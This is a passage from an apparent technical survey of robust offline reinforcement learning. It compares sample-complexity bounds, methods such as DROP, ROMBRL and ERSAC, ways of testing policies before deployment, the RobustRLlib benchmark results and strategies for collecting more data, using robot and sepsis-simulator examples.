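| Ma and colleagues, with penalty | KL | Best policy | d³/ε² |
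| Blanchet and colleagues | Total variation | Best robust policy | C₁ d⁴H⁴/ε² |
| Wang and colleagues (DROP) | Total variation | Best robust policy | C₂ d²H⁴/ε² |

The coverage coefficients C₁ and C₂ are defined differently, and C₂ can be up to d times C₁. DROP's requirement is therefore lower by a factor of between d and about d², with the upper end reached when the coefficients are equal. With 100 features, the factor is between 100 and about 10,000.

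The entry d/ε² understates the requirement because it assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over the log is at least some constant c. Since the weights at each pair add up to 1, the d eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so c cannot exceed 1/d. If the error grows like 1/√c, as it usually does in regression, the requirement is at least d²/ε². The KL bounds also have an exponential factor like P²MPO's, although Ma and colleagues shift the values before taking exponentials so that errors are magnified less.

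Liu and Xu claim that their method is minimax optimal, meaning that no method can do better in order of magnitude on the hardest problems, and they construct a family of hard problems to support this. Wang and colleagues point out that this parallel work assumes well-explored features, so it seems to leave open which power of d is necessary when the log covers only the best robust policy.

Both groups improve their bounds by estimating variances and giving less weight in the regression to records whose next-state value is harder to predict. Wang and colleagues' variance-weighted version, DROP-V, has a tighter bound than DROP but again needs full feature coverage.

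Liu and Xu also use the fact that robustness narrows the range of the value function, which makes it easier to estimate. With a total variation radius of ρ, the worst-case expectations at any two state-action pairs differ by at most 1 − ρ times the range of the next-state values. Since each step adds a reward between 0 and 1, the range is at most 1/ρ. For ρ = 0.1, the values of any two states differ by at most 10, even with a horizon of 100.

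### Histories in place of states

All these methods assume that the logged state contains everything relevant to what happens next, but a robot with only a camera may have to infer the floor's friction from how it slid a moment ago. Huang, Liang and Yang (2024), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, let the next observation depend on the whole history. With 10 possible observations and four actions, there are about 10¹⁶ histories of length 10, so they assume that each can be summarised by a short vector of the probabilities of certain future observations, given certain future actions. They consider two kinds of uncertainty set. One is rectangular and limits the change in the next observation's distribution after each history. The other limits the change in the distribution of the whole observation sequence. With a total variation radius of 0.1 and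 20 steps, the step-by-step set lets the opponent disrupt up to 88% of episodes, while the whole-sequence set allows 10%. The algorithm fits a model by maximum likelihood, discards records on which the fit may be unreliable, and penalises the robust values. It needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε² if the log has adequate coverage and the summary vectors do not magnify estimation errors too much.

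### Training against an altered model

Practical model-based methods usually fit a neural network to the log and use it as a simulator to train a policy. RAMBO, which Rigter and colleagues introduced in 2022, also changes the fitted model during training. According to *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, RAMBO alternates between raising the policy's return in the model and altering the model to lower that return. A fixed-weight penalty keeps the model close to the data.

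The same paper proposes a successor, ROMBRL. Its uncertainty set contains every model whose KL divergence from the fitted one, averaged over the logged pairs, is at most ε. Like P²MPO's confidence region, this set is not rectangular, so ROMBRL searches for the worst model by gradient steps instead of solving for it exactly. It treats the problem as a Stackelberg game with the policy as leader and the model as follower, so the policy's update includes a correction for how the worst model will shift when the policy changes.

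A toy example shows what the correction does. Let x describe the policy and y the model, with a return of 0.5x + xy, and let the model minimise the return plus a penalty of y²/2. The model's best response is y = −x. Alternating updates settle at x = 0.5, where the return is 0. With the correction, the policy accounts for the model's response, so it maximises 0.5x − x² and settles at x = 0.25, where the return is 0.0625. If the penalty is replaced by a hard limit such as |y| ≤ 0.3, the worst y is −0.3 for every positive x, so the correction is zero. More generally, under a hard limit, a small change in the policy moves an exact worst-case model only in directions that leave the return unchanged to first order. ROMBRL's main version uses a hard limit and adjusts the penalty's weight during training, so the correction matters only until the model reaches the worst case for the current policy.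 It may steady training until then, but it does not change which policy is best.

ROMBRL's theorem addresses only the sampling gap, because it assumes that the policy will run in the environment that produced the log. It bounds the loss by

√C/(1−γ)² · √( 4ε + c√(log(2M/δ)/N) + c log(2M/δ)/N )

where C measures coverage, c is a constant and M is the number of models in the set. Even with unlimited data and C = 1, at γ = 0.9 this is below the highest possible return of 10 only if ε is under 0.0025. To include the true model, ε has to be of the order of the number of distinct logged pairs divided by N. With continuous states almost every pair is distinct, so this ratio stays near 1 and the bound never becomes useful.

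The tests go beyond the theorem because they add noise that the log does not contain. The paper claims the best results on 12 simulated-robot tasks with noise and on three tasks of controlling the plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. Without noise, ROMBRL performs about as well as the best existing methods and better than RAMBO. In a preliminary comparison on nine of the robot tasks, leading offline methods lost performance under random noise with a standard deviation of only 5% of each change in state. Such noise averages out to zero, so these results provide little evidence about shifts such as a slippery floor or a heavier arm, which push the robot in the same direction on every step.

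### Uncertainty sets that guard only against scarce data

Some methods called "robust" assume that the simulator and the real environment are the same. In their 2023 paper, Panaganti and colleagues use robust value iteration as a form of pessimism for ordinary offline learning. Their algorithm, Distributionally Robust Q-Iteration (DRQI), puts a set around the logged frequencies at each state-action pair to cover the estimation error. This is the substitute for P²MPO described above with ρ = 0, which leaves only the margin e. They analyse total variation, Wasserstein, KL and chi-square sets, and extend the method to linear features.

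DRQI needs data that cover only the best policy, but its proved sample size exceeds the known lower bound by a factor of about S/(1−γ), which is 1,000 for 100 states and γ = 0.9. A method that subtracts a penalty from the reward already matches the lower bound, so there is no theoretical reason to prefer uncertainty sets for this purpose. Panaganti and colleagues expect a sharper analysis to narrow DRQI's gap from the bound. In their simulations, DRQI did about as well as penalty methods when coverage was partial and better when it was full. Neither the sample-size result nor the simulations concern a changed environment.

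In *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chenreddy and Delage (2026) place the uncertainty set around Q values instead of transition probabilities. They start from SAC-N, a version of soft actor-critic that trains N Q networks and uses the lowest estimate for each action. Suppose one network gives two actions values of 10 and 4, and another gives them 4 and 10. SAC-N assigns a value of 4 to a policy that picks either action with equal probability, although the policy's value is 7 under each network. Rectangular sets have a similar fault, since they combine separate worst cases that cannot occur together. Chenreddy and Delage's method, ERSAC, can use a set that links the values of different actions, such as an ellipsoid around the networks' estimates. SAC-N is the special case in which the set is a box.

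Chenreddy and Delage test ERSAC on logs from behaviour policies that systematically avoid or seek risk. In a machine-replacement problem, for example, a cautious operator replaces the machine early, so the log contains little data on worn machines. They report that ERSAC does better than ensemble methods in both tabular and continuous problems. They note that without extra regularisation, training can shrink the range of Q estimates to a single point, which removes the pessimism. ERSAC's targets use the next states in the log, so even a perfectly calibrated range protects the policy only against what the log leaves uncertain about the simulator, not against a real machine that wears out faster than the simulated one.

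## Testing the learned policy before deployment

Before the robot runs on a real floor, the engineers can test its policy only in simulation or on data they already have. They can run the policy while changing one simulator setting, search the uncertainty set for the model under which the policy performs worst, or estimate the robust value from logged data that wasn't used in training. The first two tests need a simulator that still runs. If only the log remains, the engineers have to run those tests on a model fitted to it, which has the same gaps as the log.

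### Changing one simulator setting

A parameter sweep runs the finished policy at several values of a setting, such as friction, and records the return at each. It measures performance in physically possible environments and can expose a badly chosen uncertainty set. For example, when the engineers used a single total variation radius, the toy robot's robust policy was to move fast. A sweep that includes the slippery floor would show that moving slowly gives a higher return there.

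A sweep may test settings outside the uncertainty set used in training, so good results do not confirm a robust guarantee. In a deterministic simulator, a 10% change in gravity usually changes the next state, which puts the changed simulator outside every KL set and every total variation set with a radius below 1. The published sweeps of RFQI and DR-SAC on deterministic robots therefore measure how well the policies generalise but do not test whether their robust values are correct.

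Even a sweep of settings inside the set may miss the worst case. For the robot that climbs a ramp and drags a crate, no single friction value lowers the chance of success below 0.54, but the rectangular set allows 0.36. The worst setting can also lie between two tested ones. Kim and Sreenath (2026) raise this objection to methods that try a finite list of models in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*. Suppose that at setting x, the robot goes left with probability x and right otherwise, then succeeds with probability x on the left and 1 − x on the right. It always succeeds at x = 0 and x = 1, but only half the time at x = 0.5.

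### Searching for the worst model in the set

In a small tabular problem, robust evaluation already finds the worst model for a fixed policy. For larger problems, *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (Wang, Gadot and colleagues, 2023) approximates the KL opponent by resampling. At each step, its method, EWoK, draws N next states from the simulator and continues from one of them, chosen with probability proportional to exp(−v/κ), where v is the state's estimated robust value. A smaller κ makes the test harsher. The paper uses EWoK for training, but engineers can test a finished policy with the same resampling.

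The test is too mild if N is small. At a KL radius of 0.1, the opponent should lower the 0.6 coin's chance of heads to 0.38. With the correct κ, the opponent lowers it only to 0.50 with two draws per flip and to 0.40 with ten.

A test that always continues from the worst of several sampled next states is usually too harsh. Kim and Sreenath point out that putting all the probability on the worst of m equally weighted samples gives a KL divergence of log m from those samples, or 2.3 for ten samples. Relative to the simulator itself, the worst of m independent draws has a divergence of at most log m − 1 + 1/m, which is 1.4 for ten draws and 0.19 for two. Engineers who trained with a KL radius of 0.2 can therefore draw two next states at every step and continue from the worse one without leaving the uncertainty set.

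Both procedures need a simulator that has some randomness and can restart from a given state. If the simulator is deterministic, all the draws are the same, and the result is the ordinary return.

Because the worst model depends on the policy, the engineers also have to repeat the search for every policy they compare. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) writes the worst model as the nominal one minus a correction that depends on the policy's own robust value function. The engineers can find that function by starting with the policy's ordinary values, computing the worst model for them, evaluating the policy in that model, and repeating with the new values. Wang and colleagues prove that the error bound is multiplied by γ in each round, so at γ = 0.9 a tenfold reduction takes 22 rounds.

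Any model found inside the set gives an upper bound on the robust value, because the policy's worst case cannot be better than its return there. An unfinished search therefore makes the policy look safer than it is. The dual form gives a lower bound at any value of λ, if the nominal probabilities are known. For example, if heads pays 10 and a search stops at a heads probability of 0.45, the robust value is at most 4.5. The dual form with λ = 20 gives a lower bound of 3.39, and the exact value is 3.78.

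*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) shows that, for one type of uncertainty set, about 1/ε² iterations are enough to estimate a fixed policy's robust value to within ε. Ten times the accuracy therefore takes about 100 times as many iterations. The result assumes that the opponent's value functions can be estimated accurately.

### Estimating the robust value from held-out data

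The learner tends to choose actions that look better in the training data than they really are, so evaluating the policy on that same data overstates its value. Engineers should therefore set aside some whole episodes before training and use them only for evaluation.

The estimate of a policy's worst-case value may be too high by chance. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022), which studies logs where a hidden variable influenced the actions, addresses this by replacing the estimated transition probabilities with confidence intervals. Point estimates give only an estimate of a lower bound, whereas intervals from Hoeffding's inequality give a lower bound that holds at the chosen confidence level for any amount of data.

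To apply the same idea to the toy robot, suppose it falls on 5% of the held-out fast steps. With n records, the 95% margin for the fall rate is √(log 20 / 2n), or 0.12 for 100 records and 0.012 for 10,000. Adding this margin and the total variation radius of 0.10 to the observed 5% gives worst-case fall rates of 27% and 16%. The lower bounds on the value of always moving fast are then 2.90 and 4.07, compared with 4.26 if the simulator's fall rate were known exactly. With more state-action pairs, the margins must be wider for all the intervals to hold at once.

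For large state spaces, Bennett and colleagues correct a fitted robust Q function using records that did not help to fit it. Each record contributes

w(s,a) × [ r + γ × (worst-case next-state term) − Q(s,a) ]

where w is the policy's estimated occupancy in the worst-case model divided by the log's frequency. If Q is correct and the worst-case term uses the right threshold, these contributions average zero. If Q is too high at pairs that matter, they lower the estimate. Bennett and colleagues divide the log into several parts, fit the functions on all but one part, compute the correction on the remaining part, and rotate. Subtracting 1.64 standard errors from the result gives an approximate 95% lower bound when the log is large.

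Strict bounds are often much wider than normal approximations. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives Hoeffding's margin for an average of n independent estimates with range b as b√(log(2/δ)/(2n)). For 1,000 episodes, a range of 10 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.43. If the standard deviation is 3, a normal approximation gives 0.19. According to the paper, practitioners usually prefer the normal version because strict intervals are too pessimistic. However, a normal interval can be badly wrong if the log contains no falls.

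Errors can also come from sources other than sampling noise. Bennett and colleagues compared fitted robust Q functions with and without the correction in a synthetic control problem with a known worst case. Λ again limits how far the opponent can change each transition probability, and values lie between 0 and 1.

| Λ | Mean squared error without correction | Mean squared error with correction |
|---|---|---|
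| 1 (no change) | 0.00024 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.0041 | 0.0032 |
| 4 | 0.0098 | 0.0087 |
| 8 | 0.0062 | 0.0057 |

The correction removes almost all the error when the environment doesn't change, but only 9% to 20% when it does. At Λ = 4, the typical error is still about 0.09. Bennett and colleagues also ran the fitting five times per data set and reported the 80th percentile, because poor fits tended to give values that were too low. That may improve a point estimate, but it raises the value, and engineers who want a lower bound need an estimate that errs low.

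Testing several policies requires a larger margin. If the engineers compute independent 95% lower bounds for ten policies, there is a 40% chance that at least one is too high. Using 2.58 standard errors instead of 1.64 reduces this chance to about 5%.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluation from logged data as a condition for deployment. A narrow interval above the behaviour policy's value suggests that deployment is safe, while a wide one suggests that the data cannot support a confident claim. This advice suits a policy that will run in the environment that produced the log. A policy leaving the simulator needs a lower bound on its robust value, which is its worst-case value over an uncertainty set of environments. That bound applies to the real environment only if the set contains it, which held-out simulator data cannot show. In *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation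 for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Gao (2020) choose the size of an uncertainty set so that its worst case is a confidence bound on the policy's value, but a radius that covers only sampling error would be too small for a policy leaving the simulator.

### RobustRLlib: the same sweeps for many methods

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, compare 23 algorithms under common test conditions. Eight of them are robust offline methods:

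| Method | How it seeks robustness |
|---|---|
| RFQI | Uses worst-case updates over a total variation set |
| RORL | Keeps actions and values similar for states near the logged ones |
| ATLA-IQL | Trains against an opponent that alters the policy's observations |
| RSC-IQL | Rewrites parts of logged states that seem irrelevant to the task |
| RAMBO and ROMB | Alter a fitted model to lower the policy's value |
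| FWM | Uses generated sequences of future states to compute values |
| PLR-PVL | Selects among the futures that several generative models propose |

ROMBRL appears in the benchmark as ROMB. The four ordinary offline methods are IQL, TD3+BC, MOPO and SynthER. IQL avoids evaluating actions missing from the log, TD3+BC keeps the policy close to the logged actions, MOPO penalises uncertain predictions from a fitted model, and SynthER enlarges the log with generated transitions. The benchmark's DR-SAC is soft actor-critic trained with randomised simulator settings, not the method of the same name by Cui and colleagues.

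The offline methods learn from logs of about a million transitions in each of six tasks: three walking or running robots, a robotic hand opening a door, a maze and a lunar lander. The main test applies 110 changes to these tasks, grouped into four levels of severity. For the walking and running robots, the mildest level multiplies gravity, body dimensions or actuator strength by 0.9 or 1.1, and the most severe by 0.6 or 1.4. Other changes include wind, friction and interference with the policy's actions. Separate tests on Hopper cover sensor noise, action errors, delays and settings that change during an episode.

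Each method trains with five random seeds, and each trained policy runs for 20 episodes per condition. The score is

100 × (return − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

with fixed reference returns for each task. For Hopper these are −20 and 3,234, so a return of 1,600 scores about 50. The benchmark averages over the changes to each setting, then over settings, then over tasks. This hides some of the failures that robust training should prevent. A policy that scores 90 under three changes and 10 under a fourth has the same average as one that scores 70 under all four.

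#### What the offline results show

With online and offline methods combined, the robust ones scored 10.3 points higher than the ordinary ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the most severe. Both groups did worse as the changes grew.

Much of this difference may come from the underlying learning algorithms. It is fairer to compare a robust method with the ordinary method it extends, as Chen and colleagues do for five of the eight offline methods.

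| Robust methods | Gain over their own base method | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ATLA-IQL | +3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
| RSC-IQL | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 |
| ROMB, FWM and PLR-PVL | +2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 |

On Hopper, a 3.8-point difference would equal about 124 in return. The only interval that excludes zero belongs to a method designed for altered observations, although this test mostly changes the physics. The two groups of online methods gained an average of 5.5 and 6.6 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed logs may cover too few of the tested conditions and the caution needed for offline learning may limit further gains.

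The three generative methods score 9.8 points more than the average ordinary method, but only 2.5 more than IQL, which all three extend. Two of the ordinary methods learn online, so the 9.8-point comparison also mixes methods with different kinds of data access.

These results do not show whether worst-case updates over an uncertainty set help. RFQI is the only offline method in the benchmark that uses them, and the benchmark does not include ordinary FQI with the same network design. RFQI's results also come from its best checkpoint, while the other methods' results generally come from their last one. The model-based methods' settings matter too, because RAMBO's adversarial weight is zero on Walker2d, one of the walking robots, and ROMB runs without the correction for how the worst model responds to the policy.

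Scores fell most when changes were combined. In a test that changed Hopper's physics, actions and timing together, RORL, the strongest offline method, scored less than half as much as in the unmodified simulator. Delays alone reduced the Hopper score by about two thirds, because a late action can make a balancing robot fall.

A policy can also earn high returns while behaving unsafely. In a simulated task where a robot arm opens a drawer, two online methods both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, but one stayed within its joint-limit budget in 84% of episodes and the other in none. Engineers should therefore record whether a policy stays within safety limits separately from its return.

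On a running task, EWoK earned less reward than ordinary training in the unmodified simulator but more under perturbation. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation* (Gao, Zhao and Liu, 2026) reports better results under sensor noise, attacks and noisy transitions without using a worst-case set. Its method adds transitions interpolated between neighbouring states in the log. Engineers should test simple alternatives like this before concluding that a gain requires robust updates.

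### Diagnosing a poor result

Similar failures can have different causes, so the table pairs each symptom with a check.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good return in the unmodified simulator, poor return after a plausible change | Radius too small, or a distance that excludes the change | Retrain with a larger radius and see whether the policy changes | Increase the radius, or use a distance that allows new next states |
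| Timid behaviour everywhere | Radius or pessimistic penalty too large | Reduce the radius and the penalty separately | Lower the one responsible, or give each pair its own radius |
| Collapse after entering rarely logged states | Poor coverage | Count log records for the states and actions just before each failure | Collect records there, or keep the policy away from those states |
| Estimated robust value far above tested return | Estimation bias or poor function fit | Set the radius to zero and compare the estimate with simulator runs | Correct the estimate with held-out data, or improve the fitted functions |
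| Good results under changed physics, failure under sensor, delay or reward changes | Changes that the transition set does not represent | Introduce each change alone | Add past observations and actions to the state, or model the sensor, delay or reward change directly |

If a policy's estimated robust value is higher than its return in a test, the two results contradict each other only if the uncertainty set contains the tested model. When the test changes gravity in a deterministic simulator, the estimate may still be correct because the changed model may be outside the set.

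Sensor errors and delays need separate treatment because they can make the robot take an action intended for another state or an earlier moment. A transition set covers this only if it is large enough to include the wrong action's outcome, and even then it does not account for any change in the reward.

### A worked case: the sepsis simulator

Bennett and colleagues tested a treatment policy in a sepsis simulator that earlier researchers had fitted to hospital records. The log contained 20,000 transitions from another policy. The reward was 0 for a death, 1 for a recovery and 0.5 for every other step. They set γ = 0.95 and multiplied values by 1 − γ to keep them between 0 and 1.

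With no change in the environment, the fitted Q function estimated the policy's value at 0.546, but running the policy in the simulator gave 0.532 (±0.002). A value of 0.5 means that recoveries and deaths balance, so the estimate overstated the margin of recoveries over deaths by about 44%. Rerunning the fit changed the estimate by only about 0.003, so repeated fits did not reveal the error.

The environment had not changed, so the radius could not be the cause. The likely cause was a poorly fitted Q function. Correcting the estimate with held-out records gave 0.532, the same as the tested value.

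The engineers could then estimate the policy's value in changed environments, where they had no exact answer to compare against. The corrected worst-case value was 0.515 at Λ = 2 and 0.338 at Λ = 4. Although 0.515 is above 0.5, reruns on the same log varied by about 0.036 either way, so recoveries might not outnumber deaths. At Λ = 4, deaths would far outnumber recoveries in the worst case. Bennett and colleagues leave open whether changes that large are realistic. People who know how the simulator differs from real patients would have to judge that.

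## Getting more data when the log is not enough

A failed coverage check usually means the log lacks records from some part of the simulator. If the simulator still runs, the engineers can query it or run new episodes in it. The new records also come from P°, so they narrow the sampling gap but not the gap between the simulator and the real robot. To address doubts about the real environment, the engineers need records from other sources, such as the simulator at other settings, a second simulator, other sites or the robot itself.

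### Querying the simulator at chosen pairs

The patrolling robot's log has 100 corner records out of 100,000, all with the same action. If the simulator can start from any state, 400 queries give 100 records for each of the four corner actions. Ordinary runs spend about one step in 1,000 in the corner, so they would need about 400,000 steps to produce 400 corner records, unless some action makes sliding into the corner more likely. Querying mainly takes engineering work, because the simulator has to accept any starting state and the engineers have to know which states to ask for.

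A learner that queries every state-action pair equally often needs no pessimistic penalty. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) study robust value iteration on the recorded frequencies in this setting, in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*. They prove how many queries it needs to come within ε of the best robust value from every starting state. The table omits constants, logarithms and a common factor of SA/ε², and uses σ for the chi-square radius.

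| Set | Radius | Sufficient | Necessary for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary learning) | 0 | 1/(1−γ)³ | 1/(1−γ)³ |
| Total variation | up to 1−γ | 1/(1−γ)³ | 1/(1−γ)³ |
| Total variation | above 1−γ | 1/((1−γ)²ρ) | 1/((1−γ)²ρ) |
| Chi-square | about 1 | 1/(1−γ)⁴ | 1/(1−γ)⁴ |
| Chi-square | above 1/(1−γ)³ | σ/(1−γ)⁴ | σ |

For γ = 0.99, a total variation radius of 0.1 therefore cuts the ordinary data requirement to a tenth, while a chi-square radius of 1 multiplies it by about 100. The chi-square requirement isn't fully known at other radii. For radii between about 5 and a million, the ordinary requirement lies between the proved lower bound and the upper bound.

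Total variation sets help because they narrow the range of the value function, as Liu and Xu also found. With n records at each state-action pair, the error in a policy's estimated value is roughly √(range/n)/(1−γ). Setting this equal to ε gives n = range/((1−γ)²ε²). The range is at most about 1/(1−γ) in the ordinary problem and 1/ρ in the robust one. Substituting these bounds gives the entries in the table.

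The robust problem needs a tenth as many queries if ε is the same in both problems. But an error of 1 is more serious in the robust problem, where values differ by at most 10, than in the ordinary one, where they differ by up to 100. If the engineers want an error of 1% of the range, ε is 0.1 in the robust problem and 1 in the ordinary one, and the robust problem needs ten times as many queries.

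Chi-square sets need more data than total variation sets because they magnify errors in estimates of small probabilities. With two outcomes, the opponent can raise the probability q of the bad one to q + √(σq(1−q)), which is about 11% for q = 1% and σ = 1. The square root is steep near zero, so a small error in q causes an error about six times as large in the worst-case probability. Estimating the worst-case probability as precisely as q therefore takes about 35 times as many records. With a total variation set, the opponent adds ρ to q, so the error stays the same size.

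Shi and colleagues extend both upper bounds to a fixed log that contains every pair, with 1/d_min replacing SA. If the rarest of the patrolling robot's 40 pairs makes up 0.1% of such a log, the factor is 1,000 instead of 40. The log is then worth using only if each record costs less than 1/25 as much as a query, or if the log already exists and the engineers only need to add samples of its rare pairs.

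### Running new episodes in the simulator

Some simulators can only run forward from a fixed starting state. The learner can still choose its own actions, which helps if the behaviour policy avoided some action in a state that the robot often reaches. Choosing actions may not help if the simulator's dynamics rarely lead to a state that needs more data.

Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, prove this using a problem with two states and two actions. In robot terms, the robot starts upright, runs for three steps, and earns 1 for each step on which it is upright. It never falls in the simulator. A fallen robot could try two ways of getting up, one that works with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.3, but the learner doesn't know which is which.

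With a total variation radius of 0.1, the opponent can knock the robot over on 10% of steps and lower each action's chance of getting it back up by 0.1. The robust value is 2.79 if the policy uses the better of the two actions and 2.73 if it uses the other. No simulated episode contains a fall, so the learner can't tell which action is better even from a million episodes. With a simulator that can start from the fallen state, 20 queries of each action would almost certainly be enough to identify the better one.

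The difference is small here because the episode is short. For longer versions, Lu and colleagues show that for any algorithm there is a problem on which the total loss over K episodes is at least proportional to ρHK, so the average loss per episode does not shrink to zero. Making falls possible but extremely rare hardly helps. If the chance of a fall is 2^(−H) per step, at H = 30 a fall occurs about once in a billion steps.

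#### The assumption that removes the difficulty

Lu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the lowest robust value of any state is zero. This holds if a fallen robot can never get up, and the learner then has nothing to learn about what to do after a fall. The assumption is weaker than Panaganti and colleagues' fail-state assumption. It also holds if a robot in an unrewarded state escapes on 10% of steps in the simulator and the radius is 0.1, because the opponent can then block every escape.

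Under this assumption, the total variation worst case equals (1 − ρ) times the worst case over a different set, in which no next state's probability can exceed 1/(1 − ρ) times its nominal value. In the earlier example, with values of 0, 5 and 10 and ρ = 0.2, the opponent can raise the probability of 0 from 0.1 to 0.125 and the probability of 5 from 0.3 to 0.375. The mean is then 6.875, and multiplying it by 0.8 gives 5.5, as before.

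Exploration now works because a state the learner rarely sees has little effect on the robust value. Over h steps, the opponent can make a state at most (1 − ρ)^(−h) times as likely as in the simulator, but the value of reaching it is multiplied by (1 − ρ)^h, which offsets the increase.

Lu and colleagues' algorithm, OPROVI-TV, estimates the transition probabilities after each episode and computes robust values with a bonus added where records are scarce. It then runs the policy that looks best. This reverses the pessimism of offline learning, since the learner can now go and check whether an uncertain action is good. It needs about

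min{H, 1/ρ} · H² S A / ε²

episodes, leaving out logarithms. With ρ = 0 this is the best possible rate for ordinary learning, and with H = 100 and ρ = 0.1 it is a tenth of that.

Lu and colleagues apply the algorithm to inventory control. The assumption holds there by design, because a backlog above some threshold puts the system into a permanent emergency state with no reward.

#### Chi-square and KL sets

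Ghosh, Atia and Wang drop this assumption in *ORVIT* (AAAI 2026) and use chi-square and KL sets, which exclude next states that the simulator never produces. Their algorithm has the same structure as OPROVI-TV, with bonuses suited to each set. For chi-square sets, they claim that the algorithm needs about H⁴(1 + σ)SA/ε² episodes, and that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

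The claim appears too strong. Suppose a robot slides down a slope for up to 50 of its 100 steps. On each of these steps it regains its footing with probability 1/2, and from then on it earns a reward of 1 per step. If it slides all the way to the bottom, one of two actions frees it and the other leaves it stuck for good. With a chi-square radius of 1, the opponent can raise the probability of any outcome from 1/2 to 1, so in the worst case the robot always reaches the bottom. The policy's robust value is therefore about 50 if it takes the action that frees the robot and 0 if it takes the other.

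In the simulator, the robot reaches the bottom about once in 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) episodes. The problem has 53 states and two actions, so the claimed requirement for ε = 10 is about 200 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. No algorithm can find the right action in so few episodes, so the claim can hold only if the omitted constants grow exponentially with H.

*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, an earlier paper that Ghosh and colleagues include in their comparison, supports the same conclusion. It gives a lower bound that grows with the ratio between how often a policy visits a state in the worst case and how often it does so in the simulator. On the slope, that ratio is 2⁵⁰. The bound that Ghosh and colleagues give for KL sets does not conflict with the example, but it contains a factor of exp(2H²), which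 is already about 10⁸⁷ at H = 10.

In experiments on a small gambler's problem and a 4 × 4 grid of ice, ORVIT lost less robust value over 2,000 episodes than a non-robust method and an earlier robust one. With the chi-square radius of 0.05 used in these tests, the opponent can make an outcome certain only if its probability is already at least 95%. The tests therefore give little evidence about problems like the slope.

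Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) handle large state spaces in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* by replacing the bonus at each state-action pair with a confidence set over whole value functions. They require the uncertainty set to exclude next states that the simulator never produces, and note that the amount of data needed can otherwise be exponential. The slope also meets this requirement, so meeting it can't be enough to keep the amount of data small.

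Before collecting new episodes, engineers can use a fitted model to compare the highest occupancy that any policy achieves for a state in the simulator with the candidate policy's highest occupancy for that state under the uncertainty set. If both are 0.2, new episodes will supply the records. If they are 0.001 and 0.2, as they might be for the patrolling robot's corner, the engineers should query the simulator or start episodes in the corner.

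### Varying the simulator's settings

Domain randomisation draws settings such as friction and mass at random for each training episode, so it optimises average performance over those settings. Soft-robust training also optimises average performance over a set of models. Both need a simulator with adjustable settings and far more episodes than a single log contains.

A good average can hide failures in some of the models, as Xu and colleagues note for data from several hospitals. If 20% of training episodes use the toy robot's slippery floor and the rest use the original one, the average value is 6.37 for always moving fast and 6.32 for always moving slowly. Training therefore favours moving fast, although moving slowly earns much more on the slippery floor. Moving slowly has the higher average only when slippery floors make up more than 22% of episodes. The engineers have to choose this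 percentage and can't determine it from the log.

If the real floor is a random draw from the training range, the average return limits how often a policy can fail. For example, if the highest possible return is 10 and the average is 9, at most one floor in ten can have a return of zero. The engineers can get a more useful bound by testing the finished policy on new random settings. If it passes on all 59 independent draws, they can be 95% confident that it would pass on at least 95% of draws from that range. This still isn't a worst-case guarantee, and it doesn't apply to settings outside the range.

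Randomisation often works well in practice, as in the CartPole tests of soft-robust DQN. One reason is that the sampled environments are physically possible. In the ramp and crate example, each episode has one friction value for both tasks, so training never includes the impossible combination that a rectangular set allows. A policy that has to work at many friction values also can't rely on the exact stopping distance at one of them. A policy with memory can learn how slippery the floor is during an episode and adapt.

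In *Hybrid Cross-domain Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Le Pham Van, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out that domain randomisation and similar methods often need a model of the environment or a careful choice of which parameters to vary. Randomising friction won't prepare a robot for a jammed wheel if the simulator has no setting for jams, whereas a total variation set allows for jams.

### Combining logs from several sources

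If the engineers have separate logs from several settings or sites, they can optimise the worst case over those sources instead of the average. Xu and colleagues' algorithm, GR-PEVI, does this for linear features. It uses regression to estimate each feature's value for each source, takes the lowest estimate for each feature, and subtracts a penalty for scarce data.

Suppose one feature describes mild cases and the other severe ones. If their values are 8 and 3 at one hospital and 6 and 5 at another, GR-PEVI uses the lower value for each feature, 6 and 3. A patient halfway between mild and severe has a value of 5.5 at either hospital but 4.5 in the robust estimate. The estimate is a lower bound for both hospitals, apart from sampling error, but here it is lower than necessary.

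The error bound depends on the size of the smallest data source, and only logarithmically on the number of sources. With 10,000 patient records at each of two hospitals and 100 at a third, the bound is on the order of 1/√100, about ten times the bound for the two larger hospitals alone. But leaving out the third hospital would remove the guarantee there.

Xu and colleagues also let analysts pool similar sources. This enlarges the sample but adds an error for the differences within each group. If a complication has a 20% probability at the small hospital, 100 records estimate it with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Pooling them with 10,000 records from a hospital where the rate is 22% reduces the standard error to 0.4 points and adds a bias of 2 points, so the estimate improves. If the other hospital's rate is 30%, the bias is about 10 points and pooling makes the estimate worse.

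Xu and colleagues applied their method to treatment decisions for multiple sclerosis, and they report that held-out records suggest it performs better at the worst source than the baseline methods do. Those records came from the same sources, so they don't test the policy at a new hospital. The guarantee extends to a new site only if the site's transitions and rewards are mixtures of the known ones. This condition can fail even when the new setting lies between two known ones. For example, if a braking robot always stops after 2 cm at one friction value and after 4 cm at another, it may stop after 3 cm at a value in between, but a mixture of the two known settings only produces stops at 2 cm or 4 cm.

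### A small target log and a second simulator

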